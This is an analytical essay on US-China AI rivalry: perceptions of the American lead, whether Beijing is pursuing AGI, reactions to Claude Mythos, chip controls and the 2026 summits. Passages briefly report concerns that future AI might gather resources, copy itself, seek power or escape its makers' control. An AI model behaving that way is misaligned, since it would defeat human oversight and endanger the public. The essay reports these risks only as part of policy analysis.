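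Trump's explanation for how the United States might fall behind is also weak. He said in July that China had "virtually no controls" on AI, so American restrictions would give China an advantage. But China has strict rules on content and algorithms, as well as censorship requirements, as The Daily Jagran notes. Those rules mostly address different dangers from those that worry American safety researchers, but Chinese companies still have to spend time and money complying.

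### Why no lead seems large enough

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, offers a psychological explanation in an essay of December 2026. When she visited Washington, several people told her that tighter export controls and measures against distillation would put the United States further ahead, so it could be more comfortable slowing down. She asked them how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concluded from their policies that the answer was always "the larger, the better".

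The question has become practical because Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that democracies slow AI development by no more than their lead. Qian points out that Chinese models have consistently tested months behind American ones, yet Americans keep saying that China is catching up or about to win. She traces this to six perceptions, which people use to argue that America can't risk regulating AI. Three concern what goes into AI (talent, electricity and data), and three concern what comes out of it (commercialisation, the use of open-weight models, and diffusion).

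The argument about talent is that China trains many scientists and that well-known researchers are returning, such as Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, and Yao Shunyu, now chief AI scientist at Tencent. Qian replies that 87% of the Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones and have too few chips for researchers to test their ideas freely. She also notes that DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. That figure could support the opposite conclusion, since a company that stays within months of the frontier with so few people must be using them very well.

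China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and people infer that it can run far more AI. Qian answers that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that China generates less electricity per person than the United States. Her stronger point is that electricity is useless for AI without advanced chips and memory, which China lacks. Cheap power lets Chinese companies run less efficient chips, but it can't make up for lacking the best ones.

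The third belief is that surveillance and a closed internet give China more data. Developers first train a model on a huge body of text (pre-training), then refine it with specialised examples and exercises (post-training). Chinese and American companies pre-train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and platforms such as WeChat keep outsiders from collecting their content. Post-training is becoming more important, and raw surveillance data is of little use for it. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training's share of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing would rise from about 5% in early 2024 to 55% by late 2026, while pre-training's share would fall from 67% to 7%. China's industry for supplying post-training data is at a much earlier stage than America's.

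The three perceptions about AI's uses rest on a different argument, that the United States is good at building frontier models while China is good at selling AI, giving models away or putting AI to work. On this view, America would lose its only advantage if it slowed down at the frontier. Qian thinks many of these supposed strengths have little bearing on frontier progress and that the claims about them are often misleading.

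She identifies three common mistakes. People treat Chinese ambitions as achievements, for example by reading a central government plan as a description of what China can already do. They treat resources such as electricity as capabilities, and they generalise from a few examples, such as two famous researchers who went home. Anxiety about losing makes Americans quick to believe such evidence.

On this account, Americans want a larger lead when they feel more threatened, so each new Chinese strength increases the lead they want. A policy of "get ahead first" can therefore postpone regulation indefinitely. Trump's answer to reporters in September fits her argument well, because he called a year's lead "a lot" but still worried about what would happen if the United States failed to win.

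Anxiety may not be the whole explanation. *The China Debate We're Not Having* (Kuo, 2026) quotes Samm Sacks of New America and Yale Law School, who said at a conference in April 2026 that "rivalry serves specific actors and specific interests". An investor who opposes regulation, for example, benefits if the required lead keeps growing, whether or not he fears China. Declining to name a figure may also be reasonable. Nobody knows how quickly China could close a given gap or how long a safety problem would take to solve, so a cautious official might want as large a margin as possible. But an official who will never say what margin is enough can't use the lead to gain time for safety, as Amodei intends.

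### Strengths that benchmarks can miss

The best reply to Qian is that China has strengths that tests of models do not measure. *US-China AI Competition* (2026), from the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, credits the United States with the lead in developing advanced AI and China with the lead in integrating AI into industry. China's lead in integration matters more than benchmark scores if the competition is what the political scientist Jeffrey Ding calls a "diffusion marathon". China's large manufacturing sector gives it many places to use AI, and its engineers can learn from each factory that does so.

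Free models may also help China. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told PolitiFact that China's larger supply of open models makes it easier for companies to adopt them. The Straits Times reports worries in Washington about Chinese open-weight models that are nearly as powerful as American ones at a fraction of the cost.

Electricity is a more serious problem for the United States than Qian allows. Her comparison of output per person is not very informative, because a data centre needs spare capacity on the grid that supplies it. Joseph Webster of the Atlantic Council told PolitiFact that the power grid "poses major and growing challenges" to American AI efforts, and Trump says the AI industry needs twice the electricity that the country now has. Even if Chinese power stations can't make up for a shortage of chips, American chips could sit idle for lack of power,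 which would narrow the American lead.

Qian's talent figures cover researchers already in the United States in 2019, so they are weaker evidence of where students are now choosing to go. Tuquero notes that Trump's cuts to research funding and his immigration crackdown have hurt international students. Sheehan sees only a possible "slight edge" for the United States in research talent.

Qian can accept much of this, because she is asking whether China would overtake the United States at the frontier during an American slowdown. A shortage of foreign students would take years to affect the best models, and a slowdown might last only months. The reply is stronger if the question is which country will be more powerful in ten or twenty years.

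American officials tend to treat the two questions as one. A Chinese advantage in factories is a good reason to help American factories adopt AI, but not to skip safety tests on an unreleased model. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin calls the underlying fear, that China would keep going and win if America slowed down, "complete BS."

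### Evidence of private belief

Historians could compare what American politicians said about the missile gap with estimates the government later declassified. Any comparable estimates of the AI gap are still secret. Testimony to Congress is a limited substitute, since most of it is public and officials use it to defend their budgets and policies.

The most useful evidence so far is Bloomberg's reporting, based on unnamed officials and others, which The Straits Times carried in September 2026. By their account, the administration was divided over how to handle AI's dangers. Bessent and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, wanted stronger protections. Bessent had helped draft plans for an independent body to vet AI models, similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and David Sacks thought regulation would stifle innovation,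 and Sacks warned that almost any guardrails could let China overtake the United States.

Bessent said in public that nothing else would matter if China pulled away, but he was apparently more willing than some of his colleagues to accept rules for American companies. He may think the lead is large enough to survive some regulation, or he may regard unsafe AI as a danger of similar size. Either view is more moderate than his remarks to the Breitbart audience. Sacks seems to say much the same in private as in public, which is some evidence that he believes it, although he is a venture capitalist and his industry stands to gain from light regulation.

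Trump's view is less clear. Sacks telephoned him in May to stop a draft order on AI security, and Trump then told reporters that the order "could have been a blocker". The version he signed on 2 June asked companies to share new models with the government voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. That month, his administration also blocked two Anthropic models on national security grounds and did not restore access for several weeks. Officials who believed that any delay would put China ahead would be unlikely to have done this. But the block did not stop Anthropic's research, only the models' release, so the government was not risking much of the lead.

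On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, from American models since at least late 2024. They said the companies had potentially acted "with Chinese government awareness". The statement shows that the agencies take copying seriously, but not how large they think the American lead is, since they could be concerned about copying whether they thought China was three months behind or two years.

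Bessent's later speeches partly support the Bloomberg account. In November he told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations that the two governments would exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and communicate about serious incidents. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the arrangement includes no commitment to slow development. This is close to the position the unnamed sources had attributed to him two months earlier, which was to manage the dangers of AI while still trying to stay ahead.

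## What Chinese leaders believe about the gap and about AGI

Xi Jinping seldom speaks about AI in public and, unlike Trump, doesn't take reporters' questions about it. So analysts infer Beijing's view from summaries of leadership meetings, government plans, ministers' articles, military journals and remarks by unnamed officials. These sources show fairly clearly that Chinese leaders think they are behind in some areas. It is much harder to tell whether they expect AGI, or think it would matter who built it first.

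### What each kind of source is worth

The Communist Party's Politburo holds a study session on a single topic roughly every six weeks, according to the translator's notes to *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). An expert lectures, Xi gives a speech, and the state news agency Xinhua publishes a summary. An anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk says that Party officials choose the lecturer and may hold three dress rehearsals. A professor who lectured in 2013 said he needed more than three months to prepare.

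Xi therefore usually uses a session to announce what he already thinks. The summary is a good guide to what he wants officials to do, and later policies sometimes quote it. But the Party edits it for publication, so it doesn't reliably show what he fears, and a subject's absence from it proves little.

Government plans carry authority too, but they mix aims with hopes. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of specialists' comments on China's latest five-year plan, CSET translator Ben Murphy calls the plan long on aspirations and short on specifics. He still finds evidence of a worry in it. The previous plan included only one call for companies to take the lead in innovation, while the new one has a chapter on the subject. Murphy infers that leaders think the problem of getting companies to lead is getting worse.

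A minister who signs an article takes responsibility for it, but he may also be arguing for his own ministry. The minister of state security has as much reason to stress foreign threats as the US Air Force had during the missile gap. People who write for military journals are further from power, so their articles show which ideas circulate in the armed forces, not what Xi believes. Unnamed officials may come closest to describing private opinion, but outsiders cannot check their accounts, and the officials may be trying to influence a negotiation.

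None of this evidence about Chinese leaders' beliefs is as good as the Politburo records that historians use to study Gorbachev. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* concludes that the United States and its allies cannot yet gather information about Chinese AI in enough detail to support rational decisions.

### From AlphaGo to the first study session

Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Patell and Guest mention Chinese military writers who mistook DeepMind for an arm of the American state. This mistake made the threat look larger, because a reader who believed it would have expected the Pentagon to be able to use whatever the company could build.

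In July 2017, sixteen months after the match, China's government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with targets through 2030. The timing suggests that AlphaGo added urgency, but can't show how much. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* points out that the plan also listed models and theories of general AI among its research topics.

The Politburo held its first study session on AI in October 2018. Xi called the technology a strategic lever for gaining the initiative in global scientific competition and urged scientists to explore its uncharted frontiers. ChinaTalk's contributor compares the summary of that session with the one from 2025 and finds that in both, Xi was concerned about basic research and foundational technology and confident about China's data and huge market. His view of China's weaknesses therefore predates ChatGPT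 and the American chip controls that began in 2022.

### Xi's admission of a gap

The second session came in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek's reasoning model surprised observers around the world. Xi said that China's overall strength in AI had taken a leap, but that the country must "face disparities head-on" and redouble its efforts. In CSET's translation, he called for breakthroughs in basic theory and a concentrated effort on high-end chips and foundational software. He listed data, a complete industrial system and many possible uses for AI as Chinese strengths. The summary does not mention the United States or give the size of the gap.

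This admission is credible because Chinese leaders usually prefer to advertise success, and DeepSeek had just given them one. Admitting a gap does help Xi demand money and effort from officials, but the weakness in chips that he named matches what outsiders have measured.

Xi sounds more ambitious in some English translations than in others, so an analyst who reads only one could misjudge his aim. CSET has him urging China to "win superiority" in AI, which suggests dominance over a rival. Jamestown translates the same phrase as "win the advantage", which could mean a modest lead.

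Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute gives the darkest reading of the session in DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's remarks, an earlier collection of specialists' comments. He thinks the leadership probably sees falling behind on AI as an existential threat. He also describes a growing sense in Beijing that the United States wants AGI so that it can gain and use a decisive strategic advantage over China. If he is right, Chinese leaders fear the same outcome as Bessent, with the countries reversed. But he is inferring this fear from a call for better chips, and the summary of the session contains nothing so stark.

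The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, treats AI as far more important than the 2021 plan did. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the earlier one. The new plan refers to winning the "strategic initiative" in fierce international competition, and Chorzempa notes that it resembles the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Both governments describe AI as crucial to strategic competition and want to speed up its development and spread.

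The plan also suggests that Beijing expects the shortage of advanced chips to last, because it concentrates on using existing chips better. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina collection that it does so because the state can do little more to speed up chip research. The plan would link data centres into a national network and move companies onto shared cloud services. About 28% of Chinese organisations' computing uses the cloud by one official estimate, compared with about 60% in America.

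Xi's next important statement was his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that he praised openness, asked for systems to monitor AI and respond to emergencies, and said that AI must always remain "under human control". Foreign guests were part of his audience, so the speech is weaker evidence of his private priorities than the Politburo sessions are. But he had told the Politburo in 2025 that AI's risks were "unprecedented", so he did not invent the concern for foreigners.

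### Whether Beijing is racing for AGI

American companies say they are trying to build AGI. Analysts disagree about whether China's leadership shares that goal, often while citing the same documents.

The more common reading is that Beijing cares most about putting AI to use. *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, bases this reading on the April 2025 session, whose summary emphasises applications and industry. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher who contributed to DigiChina's first collection, also thinks Beijing sees a competition it can win through adoption. In her view, this explains why the government did not put its main resources behind a few chosen AGI companies after ChatGPT appeared. Her argument is stronger than one based on wording alone because it concerns what the government did with its money and computing power.

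Helen Toner of CSET notes in the same collection that the session's summary does not mention large language models, AGI or superintelligence. The lecturer, Zheng Nanning, specialises in computer vision and pattern recognition, not the fields behind the recent AI boom. Toner adds that the leadership may not want outsiders to know that these subjects are central to its thinking. The choice of lecturer is also weak evidence, because Gao Wen, who addressed the 2018 session, later helped write a paper on the security risks of AGI.

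Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave Congress the same view a year later. Chan (2026) writes in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a powerful general-purpose technology and are not aiming for AGI. An article in American Affairs, which compares AI in this sense to electricity, calls this perhaps the most influential view in China. Other Chinese experts expect AGI but doubt that larger language models will produce it. They place their hopes in embodied AI, meaning robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world. An official who agreed with them could accept that America's chatbots were better and still think the United States was no closer to AGI than China.

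Jamestown makes the opposing case. It argues that the Party has two inseparable aims, to make breakthroughs in general AI and to spread AI through the economy, so an emphasis on factories does not show a lack of interest in AGI. It traces the first aim from the 2017 plan through a series of later projects:

- In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute to build agents with core human cognitive abilities.
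- In 2023 the city promised to explore new paths to AGI, including brain-inspired systems, and Inner Mongolia and Anhui held "general AI" competitions.
- In April 2025 Shanghai launched a programme that divided AGI research into subfields.
- In August 2025 the national AI+ plan set goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

Jamestown is right that a government can pursue both aims, but much of its evidence depends on the Chinese phrase for AGI, which can also mean general-purpose AI. According to the newsletter High Capacity, Beijing city's 2023 measures use the phrase almost interchangeably with "AI" and promise the usual support for computing, data and applications. Inner Mongolia's competition was about applying general AI, which can't have meant AGI because nobody had built it. The passages Jamestown quotes from the AI+ plan concern AI agents and scientific models, and fit an ordinary modernisation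 programme at least as well as a race to AGI.

The Beijing institute is better evidence, since its stated purpose is close to AGI in the full sense. But ministry support for an institute is a small commitment compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars American companies are spending. Many Chinese technology executives also say they want AGI, and Jamestown quotes Alibaba's chief executive calling it a certainty. These statements show the companies' ambitions more than Xi's.

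The newest plan contains evidence for both sides. It tells officials to "explore" the development of AGI, a cautious verb in a text that uses military language about other technologies. Johanna Costigan, a writer on Chinese technology, thinks it is significant both that official references to AGI are scarce and that they exist at all. She had argued after the 2025 session that policymakers seemed quietly willing to support AGI if it was useful to the economy and reasonably safe.

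Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, tests four interpretations of whether, and how far, China is pursuing AGI. Stokes concludes that no single one is sufficient and calls China's approach a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing, but it does not guide Chinese AI as it guides Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will.

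That conclusion fits the documents better than either simple account. It also allows for differences within the state. China's internet regulator, for example, has taken dramatic change seriously for some time. According to the Swedish site Realtid, citing Reuters, the regulator's safety framework of September 2024 said that future AI might gather resources, copy itself and seek power. Realtid's *Kina rustar för att AI ska slita sig* reports that the 2025 version described a sudden leap in AI's intelligence. But the regulator treats such a leap as an accident to prevent. In the earlier race models, this view corresponds to greater shared harm from a dangerous AGI, with no change in the value of coming first.

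### Why the prize matters for deference

At a Washington event in spring 2025, Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked why AI had not done more damage to relations between the United States and China. He said that if he were Xi and heard what American laboratories were predicting, he would find even a small American lead almost intolerable. Rinehart, who reports the question, answers that Chinese policymakers are competing over adoption instead. They may also have heard the predictions and not believed them.

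A leadership that doubts AGI would bring decisive power has no reason to give way to a country that is about to build it. It would see no great new threat to its territory or its rule, and it could expect to buy or copy the technology later. It would also have little reason to attack. The earlier example of a trailing state can show both points, and what might happen if the leadership changed its mind. Suppose racing has only a 10% chance of averting the loss, while sabotage has a 50% chance but provokes retaliation that lowers the state's payoff by 1.5. The harm from losing varies, and the other payoffs stay the same.

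| Response | Harm from losing = 2.5 | Harm from losing = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.5 | −7 |
| Race | −1.25 | −8 |
| Sabotage | 0.25 | −3.5 |

In the first column, the state does best by holding back. It has conceded nothing it wanted, though an American observer might mistake its calm for submission. In the second column, the leadership comes to see AGI as decisive only after it is too late to catch up. Sabotage is then the best of three bad choices. Deference would become attractive only if sabotage looked hopeless, retaliation looked much worse, or the United States offered acceptable terms.

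These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real danger in Beijing's relaxed attitude. Chinese leaders would have time to invest and negotiate if they changed their minds slowly, but they might have only months to decide how to respond if one shocking demonstration persuaded them.

The CNAS report offers reasons why leaders who doubt the prize may be right. AGI would not turn into dominance automatically. A state would have to use it for valuable tasks, at a lower cost than the alternatives, and sometimes the attempt would fail. Stokes describes five ways in which AGI could shift power:

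- faster growth and greater productive capacity
- more influence over the information that people around the world see
- new military capabilities
- a large disaster caused by AI that its makers could not control
- political effects that follow from the other changes

The last two could leave the country that built AGI first worse off than its rival, if its workers lost their jobs or its own system escaped control. Stokes assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is near or already exists, so his framework is informed speculation. It also doesn't show whether Xi has thought about the question this way.

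Stokes's advice to Washington shows how differently a state may act once it takes AGI seriously. He recommends that the United States run an exercise to test when it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China succeeds first. These are an analyst's proposals, not government policy, but a Chinese official who read them would find little sign that Americans expected to defer to China.

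### Claude Mythos

In 2026 Chinese officials began to worry about AI-enabled cyberattacks, a more specific concern than AGI. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave access only to a limited group of organisations so that they could repair their systems. Ten days later 中国电子报 (2026), a Chinese electronics trade newspaper, reported that people in the industry were comparing the model to a nuclear weapon for cyberspace. The article also described an opportunity for Chinese security companies, which would now have to develop similar tools.

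*AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026), an essay from June 2026, treated the model as a strategic problem. Li Yan, who wrote it, works at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing research institute long linked to the Ministry of State Security. Li wrote that Anthropic had created an exclusive club that included the American and British governments and excluded most countries. Li thought such models could penetrate finance, energy and defence systems and would make American technological dominance more secure. In Li's view, China's national security would face "grave threats" if the country were cut off from advanced models, chips and standards.

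This is one of the clearest statements by a well-connected Chinese author that an American lead could bring lasting power. In response, Li proposed that China develop independent technology and promote its own approach to governing AI. But the essay appeared in English on a website about relations with the United States, so it may have been partly a complaint to Americans.

By August the worry had reached the government, according to Bloomberg, whose unnamed sources said officials feared that the United States could use Mythos and similar models as offensive weapons. *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, the Business Times article that carried the report, says the officials also questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. They would have had less reason to want access if they thought Chinese models were just as good.

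The sources spoke a few weeks before Xi was due in Washington, and complaining about access could have helped China's negotiators. They also said Beijing was not preparing immediate action against Anthropic, but was drawing up possible responses in case Washington moved against Chinese AI companies. A government that expected an attack soon or had decided to yield would not behave this way.

Chinese observers are again treating a private company's model as part of American state power, as the military writers did with AlphaGo. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Bloomberg that people worry that American AI companies could share customers' data with their government or armed forces. The view that a company's model is part of state power was badly wrong about DeepMind, which built AlphaGo, but it is partly right about Anthropic. Although Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Trump administration,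 Washington's block on two of the company's models in June showed that the government can control who uses them.

### Chen Yixin's article

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an article on AI in the journal of the country's internet regulator. *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (Infobae, 2026), a New York Times report in Spanish, calls it Beijing's most detailed high-level account so far of AI's security risks. Chen described AI as the main arena of global technological competition and a new arena for rivalry among major powers, according to Cowhig's English translation in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026).

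He listed six risks, and a Chinese financial website reprints his wording in 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026):

1. Hostile forces could use fake videos and automated accounts to threaten China's political system.
2. New models make hacking cheaper and more automatic, which endangers critical infrastructure.
3. Foreign spies could collect more data, and Chinese users could leak secrets by using foreign AI products.
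4. Certain countries are using their advantages and trade restrictions to hold others back.
5. Opaque algorithms and automated decisions could disrupt social order faster than the law can adapt.
6. AI is changing warfare, as the American and Israeli conflict with Iran has shown.

Under the second risk, he named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as landmarks in the new kind of hacking. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that he did not claim anyone had used either model against China. He also did not discuss China's own hacking.

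Chen is unusually direct about the gap in his fourth point. He writes that the countries concerned have built up advantages in basic theory, model architecture and core computing power. He doesn't name the United States, but the sanctions lists and technology controls he then describes are plainly American. Xi's published remarks in 2025 had emphasised chips and software, and Chen also admits a gap in the design of the models themselves. The admission supports his accusation of monopoly, which would make little sense if those countries weren't ahead.

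Chen is more restrained about military power than some Americans are. He says that whoever can use algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative on the battlefield. That is a serious advantage, but much less than the permanent dominance that Bessent and Aschenbrenner describe. None of the six risks Chen lists is that another country will build AGI first.

His first concern is the Party's hold on power, and he connects it to the spread of AI inside China. More than 500 million people there were using AI products by June 2026. The adoption policy has made the country more vulnerable to foreign hackers, because each hospital or power company that depends on AI software is another target. Leaders can therefore fear an American lead without believing in AGI.

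Chen had his own reasons to sound alarmed. He was arguing for tighter Party control of AI and closer security supervision, which would increase his ministry's importance. His article also appeared eleven days before Xi was to meet Trump. Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, told the New York Times that the article set a limit for the talks by showing that China would not trade political security for a safety agreement. The day after the article appeared, China's foreign ministry criticised talk of AI threats as an obstacle to cooperation. The ministry was answering American claims about Chinese AI, but the contrast with Chen's article shows how much the official message varies with the audience.

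Chen's proposed remedies are the best evidence about deference in *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*, an article in the Singapore newspaper Zaobao. He wants more research on basic principles, AI chips, development frameworks and other core technologies. He also wants closer monitoring of where AI is heading, shared national data and a nationwide computing network. In alliance theory, this is balancing, and none of his proposals involves giving up an aim to satisfy Washington.

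He has some reason to think this can work. In June, a co-founder of Z.ai predicted that China would have a model equal to Mythos before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk. Company founders benefit from such forecasts, and Kimi K3's results in July showed that China was still well behind on hacking. But officials who believe the gap will close within months have good reason to protect their networks and wait.

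## What Washington and Beijing did when the balance seemed to shift

The two governments' actions since October 2022 are firmer evidence than Chen Yixin's advice, because many of them cost money or risked retaliation. The motives can still be unclear, since a government may restrict chip sales because it fears a rival's AI, wants to protect its own companies, or needs something to trade away later. The table classifies the main episodes.

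| Episode | Who saw an advantage, and where | Response | Kind of conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls, from October 2022 | Washington saw an American lead in chips that could shrink | Washington cut off supplies, and Beijing paid for its own industry | Competition |
| DeepSeek, January 2025 | American investors and officials saw China catching up | Washington promised to compete harder | Competition |
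| Rare earths, October 2025 | Both saw that China controlled a vital supply | Each suspended its newest controls for a year | Bargaining under pressure |
| H200 chips, from December 2025 | Washington thought its lead was safe enough to sell an older chip | China bought few | Competition |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Washington saw the gap closing, partly through copying | Each side threatened the other | Competition |
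| Summits, May to November 2026 | Trump claimed a lead, while Chinese commentators saw American anxiety | They set up a dialogue and agreed on an incident channel | Limited cooperation |

### Chip controls and self-reliance

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said it was no longer enough for the United States to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. In advanced chips, it had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". On 7 October, the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It also restricted Americans from helping Chinese factories produce such chips. Official policy therefore already sought a lead with no upper limit before ChatGPT was released, and Qian encountered the same wish in Washington in 2026.

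The first rule covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia soon offered China the A800 and H800, which kept most of the processing power but exchanged data more slowly. The Commerce Department restricted those too in October 2023, and Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20.

Beijing responded mainly by funding its chip industry. In May 2024 it created its third state chip fund, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In August 2023 it had also begun requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. That month, Huawei released a phone with a Chinese-made processor more advanced than many American officials had thought possible.

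This was balancing, but the controls caused only part of it. China set up its first national chip fund in 2014 and had wanted to replace foreign chips long before it worried about frontier AI. The American rules made the policy more urgent and gave Chinese companies, which had preferred Nvidia's products, a reason to buy local ones. Asia Times (2026) reported a consensus in China that further curbs would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. That belief makes deference unlikely, because it implies that American pressure weakens over time.

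### DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors wondered whether good AI needed so many expensive chips. DeepSeek had reported spending less than $6 million on the final training run of R1's base model, excluding earlier research, salaries and chip purchases.

Trump called DeepSeek's release "a wake-up call for our industries" and said they had to focus on competing to win, but he also said that a cheaper method could be a good thing. Several federal agencies and states banned DeepSeek's app from official devices, though they could have done so to protect their data, regardless of how good the model was. In April the administration stopped sales of the H20 chip to China, and in July it allowed them again. Neither decision is good evidence of how officials saw the AI balance, because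 both came during a trade war in which chips were a bargaining tool.

Some apparent reactions to DeepSeek were under way before R1 came out. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres, the day after R1's release, so they must have been working on it for months.

Americans also disagreed about whether DeepSeek had shown that the chip controls didn't work. Critics said a Chinese company had nearly caught up despite them. Supporters replied that DeepSeek had trained its models on the H800, a chip that the first rule had allowed, and that its founder had said his main problem was a shortage of advanced chips, not money. The supporters have the better argument about R1, but their argument also means that the controls had not yet had a fair test. But nobody in a senior American position suggested accommodating China.

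Officials in Beijing adopted DeepSeek's low-cost models as part of a push for what they call "algorithmic sovereignty", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. Xi admitted to a gap three months after DeepSeek's success, so the success had not persuaded him that the contest was over.

### Rare earths and the truce of October 2025

China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals needed for the magnets in motors, missiles and many factory machines. It first restricted exports of seven of them in April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, and some foreign car factories soon ran short of magnets.

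A larger clash came that autumn. On 29 September the Commerce Department extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on the list. Ten days later Beijing announced that foreign manufacturers would need its permission to export certain goods containing traces of Chinese rare earths. It said it would review case by case any application related to advanced chips or to AI with potential military uses. Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff.

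On 30 October Trump and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to what Dawn describes as a one-year deal to partially roll back trade and technology controls. China suspended its October rules but kept those from April. The United States suspended the new blacklist rule and lowered a tariff.

This is the closest either government has come to giving way under pressure on a technology control. Both made concessions, including the United States, which had the stronger AI models. Washington was responding to pressure over metals rather than deferring to Chinese AI, and Beijing gave up its newest controls at the same time. As Wohlforth's account of unipolarity would suggest, Beijing could still resist because the American lead in chips did not extend to the materials that industry needs.

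China kept some of this leverage. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that in September 2026 the White House was still working to get rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels". But this leverage did not stop the United States from introducing further chip restrictions in November 2026, while the truce was still in force.

### Why China bought so few H200s

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, which was one generation behind its best, to China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. Supporters of such sales argued that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and take customers from Huawei. The decision made sense only if Washington thought it could keep its lead despite the sales.

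By July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official responsible for export controls, was describing shipments as "minimal". In November, Bessent attributed "a paucity of orders from the Chinese" to their effort to build their own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He thought those chips were probably many years behind.

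If Bessent is right on both points, China is making a large sacrifice for independence by turning down better chips than it can make. That would be strong evidence against deference, because a government that had accepted permanent inferiority would have little reason to do this. Beijing does appear to have discouraged purchases of American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20.

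But Chinese companies may have had other reasons to buy few H200s. The American share of the revenue made the chips less attractive, and the licences could be withdrawn. The companies could also rent better chips in data centres outside China. WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026) cites experts who say this loophole gave China access to billions of dollars' worth of the most advanced Nvidia chips.

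Washington tightened the rules on remote access to chips on 16 November 2026, which should help to show why Chinese companies have ordered few H200s. If orders rise now that renting is harder, the companies had preferred to rent better chips. If orders stay low, Beijing's policy of self-reliance is probably the reason.

### Kimi K3 and the quarrel over distillation

In July 2026 Kimi K3 revived the fears that DeepSeek had raised eighteen months earlier. This time American officials focused on how China was catching up. Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation, and Beijing promised "all necessary measures" in response. The FBI and two other agencies made their joint accusation in September.

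The American threat of sanctions could reflect a belief that the US lead was shrinking, or that it was large and worth protecting. The threat also suited domestic politics. If Chinese companies had progressed by copying, the administration did not have to explain why its export controls had failed to prevent that progress. American companies whose models compete with cheap Chinese ones would also benefit from sanctions, whatever the security case.

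Beijing's promise was vague and easy to make, so it's weak evidence of resolve, but Beijing didn't concede the point. If it had been deferring, it might have ordered Moonshot and other Chinese companies to stop using American models' outputs and asked for nothing in return. In August, officials told Bloomberg that Beijing was preparing possible responses to American action, so by their account it expected to retaliate.

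The quarrel did not prevent talks either, and within two months the two governments were discussing AI in New York.

### From Beijing to Washington

The last official AI talks had taken place in Geneva in May 2024, under Biden. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the technical experts sent by the United States and the political and foreign policy officials sent by China. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the talks as one way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier climate talks, while the Americans treated them as a specialised channel for managing risk.

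Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). Chips were also an issue during the visit. Fudan University notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang was not on the White House's list of business leaders but boarded the president's plane during a refuelling stop in Alaska.

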